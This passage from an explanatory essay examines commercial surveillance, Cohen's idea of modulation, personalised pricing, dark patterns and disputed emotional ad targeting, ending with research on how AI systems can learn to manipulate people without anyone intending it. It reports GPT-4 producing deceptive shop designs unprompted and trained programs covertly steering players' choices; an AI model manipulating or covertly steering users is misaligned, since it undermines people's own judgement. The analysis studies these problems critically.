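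People can be shaped by their surroundings and still have some freedom. What someone becomes depends on how tightly her surroundings constrain her, and Cohen thinks everyone needs some room. She defines privacy as an interest in "breathing room to engage in socially situated processes of boundary management". That is, people decide how much of themselves to show in each setting. A woman may tell the stranger beside her on a plane about her divorce without wanting her employer to know. Because the stranger and the employer never talk to each other, she can try out an opinion or a way of life before committing herself to it. Chance meetings also give her ideas that nobody who knew her would have suggested.

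The tools people use every day also affect how they see the world. Cohen gives the example of a paper map and spoken directions from a phone, which present the same streets very differently. Search engines and social networks now similarly affect how people see public life, since people use them to find information and one another.

These networks also make constant surveillance possible. Cohen defines modulation as surveillance in which the quality and content of the attention paid to a person continually change in response to that person's own behaviour. The person may contribute to the changes, but they follow "logics that ultimately are outside the subject's control". Modulation is like a home thermostat that constantly adjusts to a temperature chosen by someone other than the householder.

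Usually a company does the modulating, and its goal is profit. Cohen concludes that modulation tends to produce "tractable, predictable citizen-consumers", whose existing inclinations companies nudge toward whatever is profitable. The same software gives people political material that suits them. She argues that citizens need some discomfort, or they will have no motive to improve anything. She calls the resulting form of government *modulated democracy*.

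There is little doubt that companies adjust what people see to make money. The last step in Cohen's argument, the political effect, is the least secure. She bases it largely on books about "filter bubbles" and on her theory of how citizens develop, which together make the danger plausible but don't show how far it has progressed.

### One week of a feed

Suppose a woman installs a video app on Monday, and it shows her fifty clips on ten subjects. She skips most of them but watches one about renovating a kitchen to the end. On Tuesday, ten of the fifty clips are about kitchens, and the app records that she prefers before-and-after films to repair lessons. On Wednesday, she presses "not interested" on a lesson about tiling. The app replaces the lessons with films that link to kitchen showrooms, because viewers with similar records have spent money after watching such films. By Thursday, its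 records show that she watches longest after eleven at night, so it saves the most appealing clips for then. On Saturday, she looks up the price of a new kitchen and a loan. The app records both searches and uses them to choose the next week's clips.

This example fits each part of Cohen's definition. The attention was continuous, and its content changed with the woman's behaviour. Pressing the button affected the feed, but the company's ranking software determined what replaced the lessons. A chatbot that remembers past conversations and adjusts its tone and suggestions could also fit the definition.

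It is harder to say whether the woman wanted a new kitchen all along. In an invented calculation, suppose that on Monday she would choose a kitchen clip over a news clip 55 percent of the time. The app detects this slight preference and devotes 80 percent of her feed to kitchens. If her taste moves a tenth of the way each day towards the mix she sees, then after *n* days she would choose the kitchen clip this often:

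80 − 25 × 0.9ⁿ percent

That is 68 percent after a week and 79 percent after a month. If her taste moves only a hundredth of the way each day, it reaches about 62 percent in a month, and if it doesn't move at all, it stays at 55. In every case, most of what she watches is about kitchens because most of what the app shows her is. A researcher would need to offer her an even choice outside the feed to tell the cases apart. Cohen writes that modulation produces preferences as well as predicting them. That requires a rate of change well above zero, but Cohen doesn't estimate the rate.

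### How modulation differs from manipulation

The video app's feed affected the woman through the whole sequence of clips, whereas the lender's countdown was a single trick used at one moment. Nobody lied to her, and every clip may have been accurate, so a regulator who examined the clips one at a time might find nothing to object to.

The customer also took part willingly. Cohen stresses that this kind of surveillance is ordinary and often pleasant, and brings favoured customers discounts, convenience and status. American privacy policy relies heavily on telling people what a company collects and letting them choose. In Cohen's account, though, a customer who states her preferences more carefully gives the software better information, so it can modulate her more precisely. Cohen therefore doubts that better consent forms would help.

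Cohen also describes a different harm than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do. They object to manipulation because it interferes with a person's capacity to decide for her own reasons. Cohen can't simply use that argument, because she thinks everyone's reasons come partly from other people. She is concerned with the conditions in which people come to have reasons, and with what happens when they have to decide something together. For example, the residents of a town may need to agree on a bus route after months of feeds that gave them hardly any facts in common. They may have little to discuss even if each of them reasons well.

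Modulation and manipulation can overlap. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, and by that definition many commercial feeds manipulate their users. If manipulation has to be hidden, whether the feed manipulates the woman depends on whether she could easily find out why she sees what she sees. A company could also use an ordinary trick within a modulated feed, such as saving a loan advertisement for the hour when she is most tired.

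Coercion fits less well, because she can delete the app. It fits better when refusing to be watched means giving up something people can hardly do without, such as online banking. Even then, she is pressured to hand over data but remains free to ignore what the company later shows her.

### Data that belong to nobody until a company has them

Modulation requires a lot of personal data. In *The Biopolitical Public Domain*, Cohen (2018) asked how companies came to have it. A chapter of the same name appears in her book *Between Truth and Power* (2019). In copyright law, the public domain consists of works that anyone may use without permission. "Biopolitical", a term associated with the philosopher Michel Foucault, refers to the management of whole populations. Cohen argues that companies treat facts about people as if they were in a public domain, plentiful and not yet claimed by anyone. She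 compares these companies to the European explorers who regarded America as unowned although people already lived there.

This arrangement grew out of a series of technical and legal decisions. In 1994 Lou Montulli of the browser company Netscape developed the *cookie*, a small piece of code that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Cookies made online shopping carts possible. They also let anyone with a server, including firms that people had no dealings with, collect data about them. An internet standards group noticed the privacy problem early, but technology companies and advertisers resisted strong controls for users, and a weaker version became normal practice while the group argued. Bills to restrict automated tracking failed in three successive sessions of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission fell back on its general authority over unfair and deceptive practices, so companies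 were mainly required to publish a privacy policy and keep to it.

Once a company has the data, it stops treating them as free and protects its databases with trade secrecy and contracts. Cohen likens this to fencing off common land. She compares it with the case of John Moore, who sued in 1984 after a doctor treating him for leukaemia used his removed spleen to develop a patented line of cells. The California Supreme Court let Moore sue over the lack of informed consent but held that he had no property right in the diseased tissue. It assumed that researchers should be able to patent what they had made from it. Cohen sees the same pattern in data, where companies have a strong claim to what they make from data that people have no claim to themselves.

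Aufderheide (2019), reviewing the book in *Julie E. Cohen, Between Truth and Power*, finds the idea striking but the analogy between personal data and the public domain imperfect. The cartoon character Felix the Cat stays in the public domain no matter how many companies print him on T-shirts, but data about a person's morning are free to take only at the moment of collection. After that, others have to buy them. The analogy therefore does more to explain why companies feel entitled to take data than what they do with the data next.

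They then sell predictions. Their software turns the records into what Cohen calls *data doubles*, profiles that stand in for people and simulate how they will behave. Advertisers and lenders buy access to groups of these profiles, sorted by how likely the people are to buy something or fail to repay. The driver who needs $400 might be in a group likely to accept a high fee, and would then see an offer designed for that group. In a traditional market, she could keep private how much she was willing to pay. Here the lender has an estimate of her limit without her knowing anything about its own. According to Aufderheide, Cohen argues more broadly that platforms are beginning to replace markets, and that regulators who know how to measure market power have no equivalent measure for platforms.

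Cohen named another chapter "The Information Laboratory", which describes these companies almost literally. Her 2018 essay quotes Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who reported in 2014 that the company ran about 10,000 experiments a year on search and advertisements. Around 1,000 were running at any moment, and each visitor was in dozens of them. Cohen objected in 2013 that companies carry out such research without the ethics boards that normally review experiments on people.

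### Zuboff, Kapczynski and the role of law

The best-known book on this industry is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that Google at first used the data people left behind to improve its search results. In 2002, she says, it discovered that some of this data, which she calls *behavioural surplus*, could predict what people would do, and it began to sell the predictions. Zuboff thinks such companies went on to shape behaviour for other people's ends, an ability she calls *instrumentarian power*. She also emphasises how one-sided the knowledge is. In a passage quoted in the media journal Jump Cut, she writes that these firms "predict our futures for the sake of others' gain, not ours".

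Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, reviewed Zuboff's book alongside Cohen's in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) and preferred Cohen's. She agrees with Zuboff that autonomy is at risk in new ways but thinks Zuboff concentrates on it too much. In Kapczynski's view, Zuboff says little about monopoly or how platforms change working conditions, and overlooks how much more vulnerable some people are than others. Zuboff also admires Apple, but Kapczynski doubts that a world dominated by Apple would be much better than one dominated by Google.

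They also disagree about law. Zuboff says that surveillance capitalism depends on lawlessness, because companies moved into areas that no law yet covered. Kapczynski replies that the companies rely on law constantly. Trade secrecy and contract law protect their databases, and other rules shield platforms from liability for what their users post. This matters because legislatures and courts can change rules they have made. Kapczynski adds that companies are trying to stop voters from changing those rules. The companies argue that data are property the state may not take, that selling data is constitutionally protected speech, and that trade agreements should limit national regulation.

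The history of the cookie gives each side some support. Congress failed to pass a law, as Zuboff's account would suggest, but courts still enforced the contracts and protected the secrets that made the data valuable. Kapczynski has the stronger argument about remedies. Zuboff asks more directly whether companies can change what people want, but choosing between the two books doesn't answer that question.

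Cohen's remedies go beyond consent. In 2013 she proposed limits on how finely public agencies may tailor their treatment of individuals, deliberate gaps between databases, and enough openness for the public to examine how modulation works. *Biopolitical Opportunities*, an essay responding to her book, is more hopeful about the state and suggests that governments could use the same data to promote equality. Cohen had been warier of such uses. She thought an agency in a liberal democracy should not track poor people's food purchases in real time, even to improve their diets.

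In 2013 Cohen mainly blamed the economic system, but her recent work gives more weight to the people who own the companies. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen (2025) argues that a few extremely wealthy men have directed the development of technology to suit their personal beliefs. She says they hope to define the human future through projects that include the quest for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across the full range of mental tasks. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, her central claim is that some of these men have moved rulemaking into private hands. Whether profit or belief explains modulation affects what might help. A new owner would run the feed much as the old one did if the cause is the pursuit of profit, but could change what millions of people see if the cause is the owner's beliefs.

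### Is this just ordinary social influence?

In an essay for Boston Review, the legal scholar William Simon accuses privacy advocates of a "paranoid style" that treats almost all unspoken social pressure as insidious. One of his examples is Cohen's remark that constant monitoring will push people's choices "toward the bland and the mainstream". Simon thinks that people behave partly according to who may be watching, and that this is often good. He contrasts Cohen's remark with the view of Jane Jacobs, a writer on cities, who thought that being seen by strangers on a busy street made people feel safe enough to try new things.

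Simon also draws on *Pride and Prejudice*. Mr Darcy controls how others see him on his own estate but loses that control among the gossips of Meryton. He becomes a better man because Elizabeth Bennet tells him what she thinks of him.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Cohen's later argument. Simon took the remark from an earlier *Stanford Law Review* article, and it concerns people who act cautiously because they know someone is watching, whereas modulation works on people who feel comfortable. By 2013 Cohen was also saying plainly that social influence is compatible with having a self, that surveillance isn't always harmful, and that large-scale data analysis can help in fields such as public health.

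Simon could still object that a good teacher also watches her pupils, adjusts to each of them continually, and follows a plan they don't control. Apart from the lack of a computer network, this looks very like modulation, so meeting the definition doesn't by itself show that a practice is wrong. Cohen's defenders need to explain why a feed is worse than a teacher, and their most convincing answer concerns purpose and accountability. The teacher wants her pupils to stop needing her, and they can see what she is doing and complain about it. Friends and neighbours also influence a person, but they have different aims. A commercial feed serves one company's aim by methods the company keeps secret, and the company may earn more if users remain easy to predict.

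Darcy's story supports this answer. He changed because Elizabeth told him something he didn't want to hear. Software that adjusted his company to keep him comfortable would have introduced him to fewer people like her.

Simon is more convincing when he says that shared data can benefit everyone. People who hide their internet searches still benefit when health officials use other people's searches to detect a new virus. He also argues that electronic surveillance is easier to check than a police officer's hunches, because officials can disclose the algorithm. But companies rarely disclose their algorithms, and a model trained on millions of users may contain no readable rules to disclose. Simon says officials who use surveillance should be accountable for it. Holding companies to a similar standard would also address much of Cohen's complaint.

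### What would count as evidence?

Cohen argues in her 2018 essay that companies need to be right about people only on average. This offers a reply to Aufderheide, who mentions bad matches, such as advertisements for shoes a person has already bought, as a sign that companies' power has weak points. If an advertising campaign raises the share of people who buy a product from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, sales rise by a fifth, though about 998 people in every 1,000 do what they would have done anyway.

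This explains how modulation can be profitable despite its mistakes, but it weakens the argument about democracy, because a company could make a lot of money from effects too small to damage most people's ability to think for themselves. Cohen's political conclusion requires small effects to accumulate over many years and many services, and whether they do is an empirical question.

An experiment could test part of Cohen's claim. Researchers would randomly assign people to an ordinary adaptive feed or to one that draws on the same material but ignores their behaviour. After a year, both groups would choose from the same menu of subjects, products and political arguments. If Cohen is right, the people with the adaptive feed should have moved towards whatever was profitable, and some of the change should last after the feed is switched off. If the groups choose alike, the feed probably just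 reflected what people already liked.

Cohen's claim that people become more predictable needs a separate test, because predictions also improve when the software does. Researchers could run one unchanged prediction program on the same people at the start and end of the year, with the same amount of data each time. If its accuracy rose more for people with the adaptive feed than for the others, this would suggest that those people had become more predictable.

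The capacity for self-government is much harder to measure. Researchers could ask people to state an opponent's case fairly, or see whether they will work on a local problem with neighbours who disagree with them. If people with adaptive feeds did as well as people with the plain feed, that would count against Cohen's political conclusion, even if their taste in kitchens had changed. But the experiment could miss an effect on society as a whole, since people with the plain feed would still talk, work and vote alongside everyone else.

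## How do companies use personal data to find and exploit weak points?

Recruiters for the for-profit colleges found people's troubles by asking about them on the phone. Software can look for similar troubles in records of what people click, buy and leave unfinished. A company usually collects data about a customer, infers a trait or temporary state, and chooses a message, price or moment to suit it. It then measures her response, adjusts, and repeats the process. The same process can help people, for example by telling someone with diabetes about a product that suits her. Its effect depends largely on what the company infers and how it uses the inference.

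### One trip round the loop

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) have described these tools. In July 2024 the agency ordered eight firms to explain their pricing and profiling software, and the staff drew on documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together the firms had at least 250 clients, from grocers to online casinos. The staff's examples of what the tools could do are hypothetical, so they don't show that any particular shop has used them this way.

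In a composite of several of the examples, a parent orders infant formula online and chooses fast delivery. The shop records that choice, and may also record how far she scrolls, which product names she highlights with her mouse, and whether she sorts a page from cheapest to most expensive. It can add her in-store purchases and information from *data brokers*, firms that trade in personal records.

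The software infers from the fast delivery that she is a rushed parent who may care less about price. The shop can use the fact that she is a parent for years, but her hurry may pass by the evening, so it has to act on that quickly. It puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results. The price of each thermometer stays the same, so a friend who compared prices with her would notice nothing. The shop then records in her profile whether she buys one, and this can affect the promotions she sees for months, including on her other devices.

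The staff also give some less benign examples. A betting site detects that a visitor is moving his cursor to close the page and shows him a list of popular sporting events. A health company finds customers whose neighbourhood is flooding and advertises stress-relief supplements to them. The betting site comes closer to manipulation than the thermometer shop does, because it tries to overcome the visitor's hesitation, which may be his better judgement.

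*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) gave this practice a name. Earlier legal scholars had argued that firms exploit biases that nearly everyone has, such as by charging $9.99 instead of $10. Calo argued that firms that study each customer and can reach them at any hour can "uncover and even trigger consumer frailty at an individual level". A firm that can trigger a weakness doesn't have to wait for a customer to become tired or anxious. Calo also discussed *means-based targeting*, in which a firm chooses the kind of appeal for each customer as well as the product. For example, a firm might tell one shopper that only two coats are left and another that the coat is a bestseller, because each has given in to that kind of message before.

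David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, found most of this persuasive but thought Calo might be underestimating what regulators could already do. He also warned that some of the advertising restrictions Calo was considering might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

Karen Yeung's idea of hypernudging puts more weight on feedback. Each response a person makes changes their next screen. *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) adds that the response also goes back to the company, which may find another use for it, and that it helps determine what the company shows other people. For example, one visitor's hesitation can change what another visitor sees later.

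Calo's term implies a wrong because it refers to profiting from people's weaknesses. Yeung's term, "hypernudge", refers to the technology, which a navigation app could also use to send drivers around a traffic jam. A company can therefore hypernudge people without manipulating them. It can also manipulate them without hypernudging, for example with a single fixed screen.

### Facebook and the "insecure" teenagers

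On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian accused Facebook of selling access to teenagers' moods. Its article, *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017), was based on a leaked 23-page document marked "Confidential: Internal Only", which two Facebook executives had prepared for one of Australia's four biggest banks.

The newspaper's direct quotations from the document are suggestive but limited. They include "moments when young people need a confidence boost" and a list of feelings such as "stressed", "defeated" and "useless". The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. It also described a weekly pattern in which young people build confidence from Monday to Thursday and broadcast their achievements at the weekend. The newspaper used its own words when it accused Facebook of letting advertisers target teenagers "at their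 most vulnerable", and it quoted no passage offering the bank a way to pick out teenagers by mood.

The newspaper also wrote that Facebook had admitted it was wrong to target young children in this way. The company's printed statement was narrower. In it, Facebook promised to investigate a "process failure", because the research had apparently not gone through an internal review required for work on young people's emotions. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook then denied offering any tool to target people by emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, relied on anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target advertisements.

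Research on anonymous data could still help advertisers exploit people's moods. Suppose it showed that 16-year-old girls tend to feel least confident on Monday evenings. A cosmetics firm could use ordinary advertising tools to target girls of that age at that time, exploiting their low confidence without looking up any individual girl's mood. Facebook's claim that nobody used the analysis for targeting is therefore the important part of its denial, but outsiders could not check it. Within ten days, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the company to publish the whole document (*CFA, Public Interest Groups Call on Facebook to Release Information*, 2017).

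In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director whom the company fired in 2017, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. According to the hearing record that Lima-Strong (2025) published in *Transcript*, she said Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like failures, and that it shared this with advertisers. She also said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated that as a good time to sell her a beauty product. The selfie example was not part of the original accusation in The Australian's story.

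In her written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), Wynn-Williams called emotional targeting widespread during her years at Facebook. She cited 2016 marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for inferring personality from what people write. These show that Facebook was interested in the subject, but not that an advertiser reached a particular unhappy teenager. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal described a more serious document, which he said was evidence supplied by Wynn-Williams that the advertising division was developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called her testimony "divorced from reality" and referred back to its 2017 denial, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their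 emotional state*.

If Wynn-Williams is right, this was manipulation even by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's strict definition, because a girl would have no easy way to learn why the advertisement had appeared at that moment. The public evidence is strong enough to conclude that Facebook studied young people's emotions and presented the results to an advertiser. Whether it sold advertising targeted by mood is still disputed, and no public data show whether such advertising would have worked.

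### Charging people for their mistakes

Companies can also use personal data for *personalised pricing*, which means charging each customer what the company thinks that customer is willing to pay. This does not always hurt buyers. *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) argued that the effect depends on whether buyers understand what they are buying.

In a hypothetical example, a product is worth $50 to each of two buyers. One knows this, but the other has misread the description and believes it is worth $90 to her. If the price is $45, both buy it and come out $5 ahead. A seller who can tell them apart keeps the price at $45 for the first buyer and charges the second $85. The second buyer still thinks she is getting a bargain, but she loses $35.

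A single price can protect people who make mistakes, provided there are enough people who don't. Suppose the product costs $30 to make and the seller must charge everyone the same. At $45 it earns $15 from every customer, while at $85 it earns $55 but sells only to those who are mistaken. If *m* is the share of customers who are mistaken, the higher price pays better only when:

55*m* > 15, or *m* > 27 percent

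If one customer in ten is mistaken, the seller charges $45 and earns $150 from the ten. Because nine customers judge correctly, the tenth also gets the lower price. If the seller can identify the tenth customer, it charges her alone $85 and earns $190. She goes from gaining $5 to losing $35, which accounts for all of the seller's extra $40.

If the second buyer had really valued the product at $90, because she liked it more or would use it more often, she would have paid $85 and still gained $5. Personalised prices can also let sellers reach people who wouldn't buy at a single price. The seller could offer the product for $33 to someone who values it at only $35, and both would gain. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Oren Bar-Gill accepts price differences based on taste or wealth for this reason, but he objects when a person pays more "just because I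 suffered from a greater cognitive bias than you do".

A competitor could offer the mistaken buyer the same product for $60, but this helps only if she sees the offer and the competitor has not made the same inference about her. Experience might help too. She will probably discover that an $85 pair of headphones is worth $50, and not go back to the shop. With an extended warranty or a gym membership, she may take years to discover her mistake, or never discover it. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2025) point to unrealistic optimism and a focus on the short term as biases that algorithms can exploit. For example, someone who expects to visit the gym three times a week will pay for far more visits than she makes.

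All this is a stronger reason to intervene where buyers commonly misjudge a product than to ban personalised prices everywhere. It also assumes that sellers can tell a mistaken buyer from an enthusiastic one, though they may not need to. If both are willing to pay up to $85, a program that raises the price until a customer refuses will charge both of them $85, whatever their reasons.

### How much do tricks and targeting change behaviour?

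*Dark patterns* are interfaces built to trick users or wear them down. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested them on nearly 2,000 American adults. After a survey about privacy, participants learned that, unless they declined, they would be enrolled in an identity-protection service that was free at first and then charged a monthly fee.

One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11 percent accepted. A second group saw "accept" marked as recommended, with no direct way to refuse on the first screen. To refuse, people had to state that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. In this mild version, 26 percent accepted. A third group also had to sit through screens of information about identity theft, with a timer that stopped them from moving on, and answer a confusingly worded question. In that group, 42 percent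 accepted.

Participants were randomly assigned to the different screens, so the screens almost certainly caused the difference. Raising the monthly fee from $2.99 to $8.99 had no detectable effect on how many people accepted, which suggests that many accepted to get past the screens, not because the service seemed good value. The aggressive version made people angrier, but the mild one more than doubled the number who accepted and caused little resentment. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. However, participants never had to pay, and some who accepted might have cancelled when they saw a charge on their bank statement.

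These screens needed no personal data and no AI. Unlike the countdown in the lender's app, the timer and the extra steps do not mislead anyone about the service, but they make refusing more tedious than accepting. Under Noggle's broader theory, this is still manipulation because it gets people to act against their own better judgement.

AI has made such designs easier to produce. Krauß and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary online shop with ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4 model. They made neutral requests, such as asking for changes that would make a sale more likely. All 20 sites contained at least one deceptive design, and the average was five. ChatGPT gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figures, but the study shows that a shopkeeper could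 end up with dark patterns without asking for any.

There is less evidence that targeting adds to the effect. The best-known study is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), in which Matz and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by "likes" that tend to go with a trait. The first campaign, for a beauty retailer, targeted women who were probably extraverted or introverted. The advertisement for extraverts had a dancing woman and a line about being watched, and the one for introverts was quiet and understated. Women were about one and a half times as likely to buy something when the advertisement matched their presumed personality as when it did not.

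The relative difference is large, but purchases were very rare. The campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, roughly one for every 8,000 women. If equal numbers saw matched and mismatched advertisements, a ratio of 1.5 means about 234 purchases against 156, or 78 extra sales. Part of this gap may come from mismatched advertisements discouraging people from buying, so it doesn't show how many more sales a matched advertisement would produce than an ordinary one.

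Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic problem in a published reply. Facebook did not deliver the advertisements at random. Its software sends each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, and it updates those predictions as the campaign runs. The extraverts who saw the lively advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, perhaps by shopping more. Matz and colleagues answered that this was very unlikely to produce the same pattern in three separate campaigns. They may be right, but the published results cannot settle the objection, and only Facebook could have made the delivery random.

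This dispute is relevant to Cambridge Analytica, which became famous for similar claims about voters. The firm obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. The quiz also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The firm worked for Ted Cruz's and Donald Trump's presidential campaigns in 2016. In 2020, after a long investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner found that the firm had mostly used familiar methods and widely available software, and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the original sample. Taking the data was a serious breach of privacy, however the firm used it. But no public experiment shows that the firm's advertisements changed how people voted, and the effect that Matz and colleagues found on small purchases gives little reason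 to assume that the advertisements decided an election.

A laboratory experiment came closer to the full process of finding and exploiting weak points. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people play a simple game. They then trained a second program to influence that imitation, by trial and error over many simulated games, and tested the second program on real players.

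In one game, players chose repeatedly between two options, hoping for a reward. A program designed to steer players towards one option decided in advance which options would pay in each round. It had to give both options the same total number of rewards, so it could influence players only through timing. A reward placed on the favoured option just as the player was about to choose it encouraged another try, while a reward placed on the other option at that moment was used up without the player receiving it. Players chose the favoured option about 70 percent of the time.

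In another game, players had to press a key for some shapes and hold back for others. The program arranged the order of the shapes so that players made about a quarter more mistakes. In a third game, players invested money with a partner. The researchers trained one version of the program to earn as much as it could and another to make the two players' earnings more equal. Both versions influenced players as intended.

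The players did not know that the program was working towards a goal, so the first two games fit the definition of hidden influence well. But the players made dozens of quick choices for small rewards and knew only what the program showed them about the options, whereas a shopper can usually stop and ask a friend. The programs were also tiny by 2026 standards and could not use language. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that software can learn which sequence of events will influence a person's choices without anyone telling it the person's weakness. Later experiments have tested whether chatbots are more persuasive when given personal information about the people they are trying to persuade.

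### Looking for evidence in live markets

Companies run experiments of this kind on their customers all the time, but outsiders rarely see the results. In September 2025, two advocacy groups and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to detect one from outside by checking whether Instacart, a grocery-delivery service, showed people different prices for the same food. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in which volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots.

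About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and whole baskets differed by about 7 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

Instacart may not have been personalising these prices. The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and people's age, sex, race or income, or, in the tests where they asked, how often people used Instacart. The company said it assigned people to prices at random and used no personal data. The evidence fits that explanation, but only 193 of the 437 volunteers sent usable records, fewer than 40 per test, so the researchers could have missed a weak link. Instacart was still measuring how shoppers respond to prices, which is one step of the loop.

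Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the price differences could cost a family $1,200 a year should therefore be read with caution. It compares a family that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest. If prices are random, most families will get some of each.

A smaller finding looks more like manipulation. Every shopper at one store could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others, so some saw a bigger discount. If the higher original price was invented, showing it would also be deception. The researchers could not find out why the original prices differed.

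Instacart told retailers in its marketing, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Shoppers later found out, and soon afterwards, on 22 December, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was ending the programme.

For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) worked with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which showed randomly chosen prices to new business customers. They used the results to train a model that set a price for each customer, then tested the model on other customers. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19 percent compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would be worse off, but more than 60 percent of them would pay less. This supports the economists' argument that personalised pricing benefits some customers and harms others. It doesn't test the concern that Bar-Gill and colleagues raise,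 because the model predicted what customers would pay, not whether they had misjudged what they were buying.

Most companies have little reason to let researchers study how they use personal data. Pricing models are trade secrets, and a study that found manipulation could lead to lawsuits. Outsiders can open accounts and compare what each one is shown, but they must guess at the data and inferences behind it. Even a regulator with legal powers has difficulty. The FTC could publish the software firms' information only in aggregated or anonymous form, and its staff found that the documents did not fully explain how some inferences were made. Several of the firms, which had an interest in promoting their tools, claimed that the tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent.

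The FTC's leaders disagreed about what the documents showed. Its chair, Lina Khan, said in a press release that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set tailored prices. The staff paper's claims were more cautious, since its examples were hypothetical and staff had not finished studying the effects on prices. Ferguson (2025), a dissenting commissioner, argued that the agency should have waited for a final report based on facts. His criticism was fair about prices, though the paper did show that tools for tailoring prices existed and had buyers.

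Lawsuits sometimes reveal what companies do not disclose voluntarily. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over its Prime subscription, without admitting wrongdoing. The agency had accused it of signing people up without clear consent and making it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The name is evidence about what the designers knew, which screenshots alone could not provide.

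According to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding ‘Personalized Pricing’* (2026), the FTC was worried by August 2026 that personalised pricing was spreading to new markets. The agency proposed a policy on when it would take companies to court, but conceded that it has no power to ban the practice in all circumstances. The law firm Willkie (2026) lists some situations that the agency said would concern it: a delivery company charging more to someone who cannot easily leave home, a hotel raising its rate for a traveller attending a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charging more to a customer who has no rival's app on her phone.

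These are illustrations, not findings, but they differ from the $85 sale. The traveller knows the price and has not misjudged the hotel room. She pays because she has to be at the funeral, so the hotel is exploiting her need without interfering with her reasoning. Better information about the purchase would not help her, though it would have saved the buyer in the $85 sale $35. A rule against using the funeral to set the price might help her, as might another hotel that doesn't know about the funeral.

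## Can an AI system learn to manipulate people when nobody intends it?

Hotel managers could decide to charge mourners more, but a pricing program might also learn to do so from past bookings without anyone choosing it. Similarly, the lender's chatbot might learn to use countdowns without anyone intending it. Training on a reward is one possible source of such behaviour. A chatbot could also imitate manipulation in the text it learned from, or follow instructions that a designer wrote. Each source calls for a different remedy.

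### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four axes of manipulation by software that a definition might combine, though each is hard to measure.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise the score its training maximises. Researchers can look for incentives by mapping how the system's actions could affect its score. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never discover the behaviour that would raise its score. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. For example, a language model can pick up a guilt-inducing phrase from a novel even though its training rewards only predicting the next word.

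Carroll, Chan and colleagues define a system as having *intent* if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Under one proposed test, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and expected none of them to do better. Applying this test requires knowing what the system expects, which investigators cannot read directly from a language model's internal numbers.

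*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask users about this, but both users and designers may misunderstand the software, and a question like "did the app try to change your mind?" nudges people towards answering yes. Researchers can also test how well people predict what the system will do, though someone might accurately predict what her feed will show and still not notice how it affects her.

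Measuring *harm* requires comparing how a person fared with how she would have fared without the system. For a feed, the alternative could be posts in date order, random posts, a rival's app or no app at all. Comparing her with her earlier self avoids that choice, but then everything she learned from the news counts as harm. Philosophers of coercion face a similar problem when they look for a baseline that separates threats from offers.

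Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. Janice's case fits neither category well, because she didn't welcome her father's open pressure but still had a choice.

### A path that runs through the user

The usual tool for finding incentives is a *causal influence diagram*. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) explain how to build one in *Agent Incentives*. An analyst draws one point for the system's decision, one for its reward and one for each relevant fact about the world, then adds an arrow wherever one thing affects another.

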